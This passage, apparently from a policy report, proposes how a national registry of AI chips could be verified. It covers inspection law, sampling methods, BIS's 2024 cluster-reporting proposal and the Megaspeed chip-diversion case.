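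If the ministry reports only one figure, the keeper's account can be wrong even if nobody in the ministry is hiding a secret project. A keeper under pressure to publish a clean account might ask whether the ministry could have overlooked some chips, and an official who does not know might say yes. A dealer who has smuggled 5,000 chips abroad might claim to have sold them to a classified customer, and the keeper would have no entry to check that claim against.

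The American nuclear ledger has gaps, but it is better designed on this point. A company that ships uranium to the Army outside the weapons program needs the receiver's signature for each shipment. A compute registry should likewise not move a chip into the defense account until a named defense official confirms that it has arrived.

### Four ways to check the defense line

The least intrusive remedy is for the military to declare only totals. The United States did something like this for plutonium in 1996, when it published national totals covering half a century. The government had made or acquired 111.4 metric tons and still had 99.5. Its explanation for the difference included 2.8 tons of "inventory differences" from measurement errors and other accounting problems. Publishing that figure was more honest than hiding the tons in another line. But outsiders could not verify any of the figures,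 and a ministry willing to invent 200,000 chips would just as easily invent a total. Annual totals are somewhat more useful, because outsiders can question a defense figure that jumps by the size of last year's gap.

Cleared inspectors could do far more with very little access. If 200,000 of the 1.1 million chips in a defense account are missing, 18 percent of its entries are false. An inspector who picks 25 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. In the third column of the table, where 0.1 million of 0.9 million entries are false, the chance is about 95 percent. A single false entry could be a clerical error, so the inspector would then take a larger sample.

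The inspector has to choose which chip numbers to check, and the ministry should have only a few hours to produce each chip, so that nobody can swap labels or borrow hardware. The military may object that the list of sites is secret. But an inspector could visit a few sites under the same clearance rules as the technicians who maintain the racks, which seems to add little risk. Refusal to cooperate is a harder problem, as the American safety board has found.

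A parallel military accountant would be easier for a ministry to accept. The accountant would keep a full list of chip serial numbers inside the classified system, follow the civilian registry's definitions and forms, and give the keeper a total. The Department of Energy accounts for its weapons sites in roughly this way. This arrangement should catch theft and honest mistakes, which the military also has reason to want caught. It would be much weaker against a minister who wanted a false figure, because the accountant would work for that minister. The accountant should at least report to someone other than the commanders who use the chips, and the national auditor should be able to see the list.

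The keeper can also check purchase records. The sales records of the few chip manufacturers and the large server makers would show roughly how many chips went to the defense ministry and its contractors. If they show 0.92 million and the ministry claims 1.1 million, the ministry has to explain where it got the other 180,000. The check needs no access to a secret site, though some contracts are classified and an intelligence agency may buy through a company that hides its involvement. Purchase records also show only what the military received, so they would not reveal the later theft of 50,000 chips from a warehouse.

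The best combination is purchase records and inspectors with security clearances, because the records set an upper limit on the defense figure and the inspectors can check whether the chips are still there. A military accountant would have to keep the list from which the inspectors draw their sample. Totals alone are worth accepting only if a government will agree to nothing else.

The statute should also require the keeper, if the ministry refuses a check, to report the whole defense line as unverified and add it to the unexplained chips. In the example, the published gap would rise from 0.2 million to 1.1 million, and the ministry could not shrink it by declaring a higher figure. The keeper could do this without entering a military building, and the ministry would have a reason to let the inspectors see their 25 chips.

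## Inspecting private sites under the chemical weapons and nuclear treaties

Most AI chips are in private buildings, and in the United States the owner of a building can usually refuse entry to a government inspector who has no warrant. Congress dealt with this problem in the laws it passed in 1998 and 2006 to carry out two treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States joined in 1997, lets foreign inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants to check that nobody makes weapons there. The Additional Protocol, a supplement to the country's IAEA safeguards agreement, lets nuclear inspectors visit companies that may hold no nuclear material, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts. Congress could adapt much of the text of these laws for data centers, although the fines are far too small for companies that own AI chips.

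### Who has to declare

The 1998 law covers anyone in the country who produces, processes, consumes, imports or exports a chemical subject to the convention. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, they must keep records and file reports, but the government may ask only for "the minimum amount of information" that the international inspectors need. BIS collects the reports, and according to its *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, companies declare what they did last year and what they expect to do next year. Declarations of planned activity would be useful in a compute registry, because a keeper that knows about a planned delivery of 20,000 chips can ask where they went.

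The inspection thresholds in BIS's *Part 716* depend on how dangerous a chemical is. A plant is open to inspection if it makes more than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals, or more than 200 metric tons of the most common ones. For a middle group, the threshold for inspection is ten times the threshold for filing a declaration, so many plants file declarations with BIS but get no routine inspections. A compute registry could require a declaration from anyone with 100 advanced chips and limit routine inspections to sites with 1,000.

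A smuggler would then keep every site at 900 chips, so the keeper would also need a way to inspect small sites. The convention allows for this through challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that one country requests because it suspects a site in another. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Challenge inspections* (2011), inspectors can visit private sites that do not have to file anything.

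The 2006 law applies to uranium mines, some nuclear research and the manufacture of specialized equipment. If the IAEA finds an inconsistency in a company's report, the eCFR's *Part 784—Complementary Access* (2008) normally gives the company 15 days to explain it. The IAEA asks for a visit only after that, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. Most discrepancies in a chip count would probably be clerical, and a letter would settle them more cheaply than an inspection.

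### Notice, consent and warrants

Under both laws, the international inspectors notify the US government, which sends the company written notice and asks whether it consents.

| | Chemical weapons law (1998) | Additional Protocol law (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice from the inspectors | 24 to 120 hours for routine visits | Usually 24 hours |
| Company's time to consent | 4 hours | 4 hours |
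| If the company refuses a routine visit | Administrative warrant | Administrative warrant |
| Maximum civil fine for blocking access | $25,000 a day | $25,000 a day |
| Maximum civil fine for a records violation | $5,000 | $25,000 |

The fines are the amounts in the statutes, before any adjustment for inflation. Anyone who knowingly breaks the chemical law's rules on access or records can also go to prison for up to a year.

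Both laws let a company refuse consent "for any reason or no reason", but they also make it an offense to willfully refuse an inspection that the law authorizes. The two provisions are consistent only if a company can refuse without committing an offense until the government has a warrant. BIS applies for one if the company has not agreed within four hours, and the judge normally hears only the government's side.

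An administrative warrant does not require evidence that the company has done anything wrong. For a routine chemical inspection, the U.S. Code requires the judge to issue the warrant promptly if a sworn statement covers certain points, including the purpose of the visit, the areas and documents to search, the dates, and how the inspectors chose the site. For the most common chemicals, inspectors must choose sites at random, for example with software that accounts for geography and what they already know about each site.

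Challenge inspections are harder to enforce. If the company refuses one, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning evidence that gives good reason to believe someone has broken the law. A foreign government's suspicions may not meet that standard. The President can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The United States could therefore be unable or unwilling to carry out the inspections most likely to detect a violation. The AI treaty that Scher and colleagues propose relies partly on challenge inspections, so these restrictions would be a poor model for it.

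Under the 2006 law, the government can get an administrative warrant to inspect a site if specific evidence suggests that a company's report is wrong or if the site was chosen under a neutral plan. When the protocol requires access within two hours, officials may enter without consent or a warrant to the extent the Constitution allows, which Congress left to the courts to decide.

### Trade secrets

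Chemical companies worried that foreign inspectors would steal their secrets. Unless the convention requires otherwise, the U.S. Code bars inspectors from seeing financial, pricing, personnel and research data, and sales data other than shipment records. It also forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. The same data exclusions would suit a data center well, because an inspector who counts chips needs the shipping records but not the research code.

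BIS's *Part 718* treats plant designs as confidential information, which the public cannot obtain through freedom-of-information requests. The government can still release it in the national interest, but must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hear its objections. Under the U.S. Code, a federal employee who knowingly leaks it faces up to five years in prison. If an inspector's actions amount to taking a company's property, the company can sue the United States for compensation.

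The Additional Protocol rules rely more on what happens during the visit. The American escorts can remove sensitive papers from an office and cover equipment. If this prevents the inspectors from finishing their work, the escorts must make every reasonable effort to find another way to answer their questions. The inspectors may not take away a document, photograph or sample without the escorts' consent.

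### BIS as host

Besides processing the paperwork, BIS leads the chemical inspections and accompanies the inspectors throughout. An FBI special agent also accompanies them. If a company asks, BIS sends a free advance team to help it prepare. Congress barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency from sending anyone on the inspections, presumably so that companies would not fear a pollution case.

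The United States submitted its first industry declarations in March 2000 and completed its first inspection that May. By February 2006, BIS had passed on about 7,400 declarations and amendments and hosted 67 inspections, roughly one for every 110 filings. The hundredth inspection had taken place by January 2009, which works out to about a dozen a year. According to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Tracks 725 Firms' Chemicals for Weapons Treaty Compliance* (2025), about 725 businesses report. Inspecting each of them once at that pace would take sixty years, though many are below the inspection thresholds. A dozen inspections a year would cover the largest AI clusters every year or two, but smaller owners would have little reason to fear an inspection.

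The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its objective as minimizing disruption and protecting confidential information while demonstrating compliance. The leader of its team also decides whether an inspector's request to see a room or a record is reasonable. This gives an official of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, a say in what the inspectors see. That is tolerable when the inspectors work for an international body and can report that someone obstructed them. A domestic registry run by the bureau would have no outside inspectors, so the bureau's own inspectors would have to be suspicious of the companies they visit.

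### Why Congress required warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to businesses as well as homes. The leading case on routine inspections is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the work areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused, although the safety law allowed inspectors to enter without a warrant.

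The Court ruled 5–3 for the owner. It held that the government needed a warrant, but could get one by showing either specific evidence of a violation or a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria. The justices worried that inspectors without a warrant would have too much freedom to decide whom to search. A neutral plan limits that freedom without requiring suspicion, which is why the 2006 law uses the same two grounds.

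Some businesses get less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard that took cars apart, found that the owner had no license or record of his vehicles, and searched the yard without a warrant. They found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry. For such industries, a law can authorize inspections without a warrant if it meets three conditions:

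1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The law is a fair substitute for a warrant, because it tells owners to expect inspections and limits when, where and what the inspectors may search.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made it harder to use this exception. A city ordinance required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court voted five to four to strike down the inspection requirement because owners had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. The majority said the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels did not qualify because running one posed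 no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

### Are data centers closely regulated?

Data centers probably don't count as a closely regulated industry at present. They need building permits, grid connections and often air-quality permits for their backup generators, but hotels don't count as closely regulated either, even though they need licenses and have to follow health rules. Export controls restrict where a chip may go, but mostly don't cover how its owner runs it within the country.

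Congress could try to change this by licensing large clusters. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said that warrantless inspections do not require an industry to have a long history of regulation. Otherwise, it pointed out, the government could never inspect a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power this way. If a court accepted that very large AI systems could cause a catastrophe, it might treat the clusters that train them the same way.

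The second condition in *Burger* would still be a problem. A junkyard can sell a stolen door within hours, so waiting for a warrant may defeat the search. Moving several thousand chips out of a data center takes trucks, technicians and probably days. The government can usually get an administrative warrant faster than that, so it is hard to argue that warrantless inspections are necessary. A registry that depended on the exception might also lose its right of entry in its first lawsuit. Asking for warrants is much safer, and takes the keeper an occasional afternoon of paperwork.

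### Why records are easier to get than entry

The Supreme Court gives agencies far more freedom to demand information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), it upheld an order requiring salt companies to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling. The Court said an agency may investigate because it suspects the law is being violated, or "even just because it wants assurance that it is not." The demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably clear and relevant to its work. A registry keeper's request for a list of each owner's chips would easily meet this test.

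In *Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984), a Labor Department official walked into the lobby of a North Dakota motel and restaurant and served a subpoena for its payroll records. The company argued that he needed a warrant. The Court unanimously disagreed, because he had not gone beyond the public lobby and the company could challenge the subpoena in court before facing any penalty. To search the back office for the same records, however, he would have needed consent or a warrant under *Barlow's*.

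This difference is sensible because a company that receives a demand can read it, call a lawyer and find the papers itself, while an inspector in the building may see things that have nothing to do with the visit. *Patel* allows demands for records as long as the company can object first. If an officer reasonably suspects that someone will alter a register in the meantime, the officer can guard it until a judge decides.

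A keeper can learn a lot this way because several companies hold records about the same chips. The manufacturer knows what it shipped, the landlord meters the electricity, and a repair company logs what it received. An owner who lies has to give an account that matches all of these records. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that BIS relied on for its 2024 reporting proposal, also covers both reports and inspections, but the constitutional difference between the two remains. Records cannot prove that a chip is still in its rack, so the keeper will need to visit some sites.

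### Unannounced inspections in Europe

Under Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can inspect companies without warning if it suspects them of fixing prices or abusing a dominant position. Its inspectors can enter business premises, examine and copy records, ask staff for explanations, and seal rooms for as long as necessary. A company must submit to the inspection if the Commission has ordered it by formal decision.

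A company that still refuses faces a fine of up to 1 percent of its yearly turnover, and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover until it cooperates. In 2008 the European Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal on a door. American law has no comparable penalties for companies that refuse the treaty inspections.

Courts are still involved, but mostly after the inspection. The Commission's inspectors cannot force entry themselves and have to ask the national authorities for help. Where national law requires a judge to approve that help, the judge checks that the Commission's decision is genuine and that the planned force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU courts can rule on whether the decision is lawful, and a company can challenge it there after the inspection.

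Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, argued that the Commission should need a court's permission before an inspection. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in June 2015, but it annulled two of the three inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors before the first visit about a separate complaint against a subsidiary, and they came across documents about it while searching for something else. A data center operator could fairly raise the same objection if export investigators briefed a registry inspector on what else to look for.

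The Commission's competition powers let it inspect only when it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, so they would not cover a random count of chips. The Euratom treaty is a better precedent. It gives the Commission's nuclear inspectors access at all times to the places where people handle nuclear material. If an operator resists, the president of the Court of Justice must rule within three days, and in an emergency the Commission can itself order the inspection and seek approval afterwards. A European compute registry could probably combine this kind of routine entry with the fines from competition law.

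### A visit to a leased data center

Suppose Congress has created a registry with the notice and consent rules of the Additional Protocol law. The keeper randomly selects a 100-megawatt data center, which a landlord leases to three tenants. A cloud company uses about 60 megawatts and has declared 1,300 racks with 32 H100s each, or 41,600 chips. An AI developer uses about 30 megawatts and has declared 650 similar racks, or 20,800 chips. A bank uses the remaining 10 megawatts for ordinary servers and has declared no AI chips.

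On Monday at 9 a.m. the keeper notifies all four companies that an inspector will arrive the next morning. They have until 1 p.m. to answer. The landlord and the cloud company agree. The developer refuses because it is partway through a training run, and the bank does not reply, but neither has broken the law yet.

That afternoon the keeper's lawyer applies to a federal magistrate judge for a warrant. The case for inspecting the developer is simple because it has declared chips and a neutral plan selected the building. The case for inspecting the bank is harder because it has no declaration to check. The plan should therefore cover every room in a selected building, and the lawyer can explain that a room with no declared chips is an easy place to hide them. The judge signs a warrant for both tenants, with dates and a list of what the inspector may examine.

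If the developer still refused to let inspectors in, a fine of $25,000 a day would do little to deter it, because its chips are worth about $1 million a day at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. A stronger deterrent is that a judge could hold its managers in contempt of court.

Both treaty laws allow the "owner, operator, occupant, or agent in charge" to consent, which in a shared building could mean several people. The landlord can consent to inspection of the gate, corridors, loading dock and electricity meter room, but not of a tenant's locked cage, even if the landlord has the key. The Supreme Court held in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room, and the same reasoning should protect a tenant's racks.

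The cloud company can consent to a count of its own machines. The inspector does not have to ask its customers, because they rent computing time and have no control over the racks. A customer that keeps its own server in a locked cabinet must give its own consent. BIS's rules treat anyone who consents as claiming the authority to do so, but an inspector should not rely on a night guard's consent, so the declaration should name someone who has that authority.

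**What the inspector may open.** A team of four, splitting up the racks and spending a minute on each, can walk past all 1,950 declared racks in about eight hours. This would reveal missing racks but not racks full of empty server cases, so the inspector also picks 60 of each tenant's racks at random to open. If a tenant has emptied 5 percent of its racks, the chance of finding at least one emptied rack is about 95 percent.

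At each chosen rack, a technician displays the chips' serial numbers on a screen and the inspector compares them with the declaration. Because someone could fake the display, she also asks the technician to shut down and open a few servers. Shutting them down could interrupt the developer's training run, so she puts numbered seals on those servers and returns when the run pauses. In the bank's room, she looks at enough machines to see that they are ordinary servers. An inspector would need a security clearance to check a room that an intelligence agency used.

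Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could also install security cameras to check that declared chips stay in the building. A warrant for a two-day visit would not cover the cameras, so the keeper would need the tenants' agreement or a law that made cameras a condition of running a large cluster.

Customer files stay closed during the inspection because the warrant does not list them and the customers have not consented to a search. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also generally bars cloud companies from giving the government the contents of a customer's files without the customer's consent or a warrant based on probable cause. The technician should use an account that shows only serial numbers.

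The inspector leaves the building with the list of serial numbers, photographs of labels, copies of delivery and removal logs, and a record of the seals. She takes no disks, model files or network plans. Each tenant gets a copy of what she took from its space and can mark trade secrets before she files the material.

Now suppose three of the 60 racks in the sample contain empty cases. The 96 missing chips suggest that about 1,040 are missing from the whole hall, so the inspector extends her count under the same warrant. The developer says that it sent the chips away for repair. She can demand the shipping records and ask the repair company for its records too. If these contradict the developer and she wants to search its offices for proof of smuggling, she would first need an ordinary criminal warrant. The Supreme Court likewise held in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) that fire investigators need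 one when they start looking for evidence of arson.

### Clauses for a registry statute

The 2006 law let the President choose which agencies would enforce it. A registry statute should name the keeper, since a President could otherwise hand the work to a promotional body. For records and inspections, it would need at least these clauses:

1. **Declarations.** Owners and operators report their chips and planned deliveries, and name a person who can answer an inspection notice at any hour. Landlords list their tenants and each tenant's power supply. The keeper sets the thresholds by regulation.
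2. **Records.** The keeper may demand records from owners, landlords, sellers and repair companies. A company can object to a judge before any penalty applies, but must preserve the records in the meantime.
3. **Selection.** The keeper publishes a neutral plan for choosing sites, such as a random draw weighted by capacity, that includes rooms without declared chips. It may also choose a site on specific evidence, whether or not anyone has declared it.
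4. **Consent.** Companies get 24 hours' notice and four hours to reply. Each tenant answers for its own space, and silence counts as refusal.
5. **Warrants.** A judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant on either ground for selection, after a sworn statement that covers a fixed list of points. The warrant allows a larger sample if the first one turns up missing chips.
6. **Urgent cases.** If the keeper has evidence that someone is about to move chips, it can ask a judge by telephone for permission to seal the doors of a hall until inspectors arrive.
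7. **Scope.** Inspectors may see racks, labels, serial numbers and shipping records. They may not open customer files, model weights or research code.
8. **Confidentiality.** Entries are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and leaking them is a crime. The keeper may give evidence of smuggling to export investigators, who may not direct its inspections.
9. **Penalties.** The fine for defying a warrant rises with the size of the cluster. At $50 a day for each declared chip, the developer would owe $1.04 million a day, slightly more than its chips could earn. For undeclared chips, where there is no number to multiply, the fine is a share of turnover.
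10. **Foreign inspectors.** If the country joins a treaty on AI, the keeper may admit international inspectors under the same rules. Its staff escort them, and must record in writing each request they turn down and the reason.

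## The US export control bureau as registry keeper

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the first federal attempt to register large AI clusters. In 2024 it surveyed the companies it believed were building the most powerful AI models and proposed that they report every quarter. The attempt ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. BIS still controls exports of AI chips and probably knows more about where they go than any other American agency. But it learns little about chips that stay in the United States, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell AI abroad.

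### A register for fifteen companies

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, issued on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to disclose its existence, location and total computing power. Companies developing the most powerful models had to describe that work, their security measures and the results of their safety tests.

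The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning advanced AI models. The survey could therefore have missed a cloud company that owned a large cluster and rented all of it to others. That September, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have covered cluster owners whether or not they trained models.

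Under the proposal, a company would report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also report any cluster networked at more than 300 gigabits per second and capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. These thresholds are consistent with each other, since a 10^20 cluster running at 40 percent of its peak speed would take about 29 days to finish a 10^26 training run. But they are far too high for a registry that supports a strict treaty. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which a cluster just below the BIS threshold could finish in seven hours.

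Companies would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, and included anything they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions. A company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. These plans, like the forecasts in chemical weapons declarations, would have let BIS learn about a cluster before anyone switched it on.

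BIS expected zero to 15 companies to qualify, all large technology companies, and estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. This is a small burden for a company with a $4 billion cluster.

The proposal had worse faults as a register. A company had to report when it acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster, but the text did not mention selling or dismantling one. After seven quarters with nothing new to report, a company could stop filing. Unless BIS asked, BIS's records would have shown chips arriving but never leaving, so it could not have balanced the two as nuclear accountants do. The topics BIS had to ask about also all concerned models. It could ask where a cluster was, as the executive order intended, but the proposed text did not require it to.

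The networking condition also left a loophole. A company could split a cluster into halves joined by a slower link, and each half might fall below the threshold. As distributed training improves, the halves could still work on the same job.

### Converting the threshold into chips

An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which means that each number takes up 16 binary digits. The threshold therefore works out as:

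10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. Nvidia's GB300 systems, which data centers were installing in 2026, use chips that do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the same precision, so 40,000 chips are enough. Chips also run faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and the proposed rule did not specify a precision. It counted operations "for AI training", which developers often do with 8-bit numbers and have begun to do with 4-bit numbers.

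| Precision | H100s needed to reach 10^20 | GB300 chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 4-bit | Chip does not support it | About 6,700 |

The owner of 30,000 GB300 chips could have claimed in good faith to be below the threshold, while BIS thought it was above.

BIS has a better measure in its export rules. Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 at either 16 or 8 bits, because halving the precision doubles the speed. A registry that used TPP would avoid most of the argument about precision. Its keeper would still have to adjust the threshold as chips and training methods changed.

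### A Korean War law for AI

BIS had no AI statute to rely on, so it used section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to organize industry for the Korean War. The section lets the President require reports and records from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". It also lets officials inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. On paper, the section covers all five powers a registry keeper needs. But the proposed rule used only the power to demand information. A company could also still have insisted on a warrant before letting an inspector in.

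The penalties are weak. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Under a general sentencing law, a company's fine can reach $200,000, roughly the price of five advanced chips. Managers would worry more about prison, but prosecutors would have to prove that the managers acted willfully.

Section 705 is stronger on confidentiality. The government may not publish business secrets it collects this way unless the President finds that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. An official who leaks them can go to prison. BIS described the cluster data as extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

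The power to demand information exists to carry out the act, so BIS had to connect its register to national defense. The act defines national defense broadly, to include energy production, homeland security and space. BIS argued that makers of military equipment already used AI, and that the government had to know whether American companies could supply more of it. The reports would also help the government decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of powerful models. BIS thus had a legal reason to present the register partly as a service to the industry it would be checking, which is awkward for a record meant to be neutral.

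Critics objected that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to get factories to produce things, not to supervise a technology indefinitely. Grabow (2026) makes a broader complaint in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. He argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to make the act a general tool for intervening in the economy.

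This objection seems stronger against the reports on safety tests than against the cluster register, and BIS might well have lost a court case over the first and won one over the second. Section 705 expressly allows studies of what American industry can produce, and a list of large clusters is close to that. The quarterly schedule with no end date is harder to defend, since BIS's industry surveys have usually been one-time. In the summer of 2024, the Supreme Court also ended the practice of courts deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

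### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered a review of what agencies had done under it. BIS had not finalized its rule, so no company ever had to send a quarterly report. There is no public account of what happened to the survey answers, which section 705 keeps confidential. They would be of little use now because they describe early 2024, before Nvidia had shipped any GB300s.

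The act is still in use. Most of its powers, including section 705, are temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing them. They were due to expire in September 2025, but the administration turned to the act in October 2026 to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. In November, BIS and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on industrial 3D printing, Newsroom America reported. Section 705 is BIS's usual authority for such surveys.

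BIS holds its survey powers under a 2012 order, separate from the one Trump revoked, so it could probably send cluster owners a new survey whenever the White House allowed it. Surveying fifteen companies would be a small job for an office that is about to question 500. But a lasting registry needs its own statute, because answers to a second survey would go out of date as fast as the first ones did, and a later president could again decline to ask.

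### What export licenses reveal

A company applying for an export license tells BIS the buyer, end user, quantity and intended use of the goods. For countries where AI chips need a license, BIS therefore has something like the first entry in a registry. It has much less information about where the chips go after the sale. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* points out that export controls work mainly at the point of sale and depend on what buyers declare. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and server makers, and individual chips are much harder to trace once they are inside finished servers.

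Most sales to Southeast Asia did not need a license until a BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report them. BIS should therefore get a record of most new chips that enter these five countries, even where it does not have to approve the sale.

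The rule also covers remote access. It had been generally legal for a Chinese company to rent chips in Malaysia and use them without importing any. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a total of 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s, or about 200 GB300s at their fastest setting (fewer than three full racks). Measured in H100s, that is about 1/130 of the cluster threshold that BIS proposed in 2024.

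Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Exporters and data centers must also look into who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS will thus learn who rents some of the chips, information that sales records don't contain. The rule also counts linked data centers together if they share work as a single system, so splitting a cluster would be less useful than under the 2024 proposal.

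But an operator without such customers has no reason to apply. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Companies that follow this sensible legal advice will have less to disclose to BIS.

What licensing data covers also changes with policy. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. That May it said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it. A registry has to count the same things every year so that people can tell whether a change in the figures comes from the chips or from the rules.

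### What BIS cannot see at home

Nvidia needs no license to sell 50,000 chips to a company in Virginia, and the buyer needs none to resell them in Ohio. BIS gets no routine report of either sale. Its best information is about countries where the United States worries about smuggling, but a large share of the world's AI chips are in American data centers.

Outsiders have to estimate the domestic holdings. Epoch AI, a research group, carefully divides Nvidia's revenue among the biggest buyers using earnings statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending, but such estimates can be far off. In August 2026 ServerNews, a Russian technology site, described a Guardian investigation that had obtained internal Microsoft documents and found that the company had deployed 2.2 million AI chips, half the number experts had forecast. If experts can be wrong by about two million chips on one of the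 world's most closely watched companies, the government needs declarations from the owners.

Nvidia may soon know more than BIS about where its exported chips are. It plans to require location checks from specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has not given a start date, and researchers put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, where companies have built many data centers. The plan does not cover American clusters.

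### Had anyone counted Megaspeed's chips?

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, partly to Chinese customers. American officials suspect that some of its chips ended up in China. The company denies smuggling, and nobody has charged it. Its case is useful here because several people have tried to count its chips and got different results.

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, brings the reported figures together. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. That left:

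136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many were there. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. The published figures are not enough to determine whether all 50,000 chips are in warehouses or many are in China.

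It was odd for the government to rely on Nvidia for the audit. Nvidia had the sales records and the engineers, but it had made billions of dollars from Megaspeed and had reason to hope that every chip would be found. A government count with serial numbers would have been more credible, including to people who believe Megaspeed.

The Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed when Senator Tom Cotton (2025) asked it to in October 2025. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. Investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive.

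BIS had also inspected a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia in late 2024 and, according to Tom's Hardware, found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates. A visit like this shows that something is unusual but not how many chips are missing. With a registry, the inspectors could have brought a list of serial numbers and asked to see ten chips chosen at random. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were missing, there would have been a 99 percent chance that at least one of the ten was among them. If all ten had turned up in warehouses, Megaspeed would have had good evidence in its favor.

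Another problem is how the investigation was handled. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which draws on reports in larger newspapers, describes how investigators were told in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS. Nvidia's top lawyer had telephoned Kessler weeks earlier. The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its work and then took over the case.

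The order of events does not prove that the call led to the instruction, or that the instruction slowed anything. Nvidia says its lawyer called to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. According to a Commerce official, Kessler wanted the agents to follow the usual rules and never told them to share information with Nvidia. The joint statement presents the Justice Department's takeover as the next step after BIS's enforcement work. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts affected the case.

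If a registry keeper routed contact with companies through one political appointee, that person could decide when an inspector may ask the largest chip maker for its sales records, on which the whole count depends. A single contact can sensibly prevent conflicting requests to a company, but the statute should let inspectors ask for these records directly. The keeper should also publish a log of its contacts with companies, as Japan's nuclear regulator does. With such a log, Nvidia's call would have been public within weeks instead of appearing in newspapers more than a year later.

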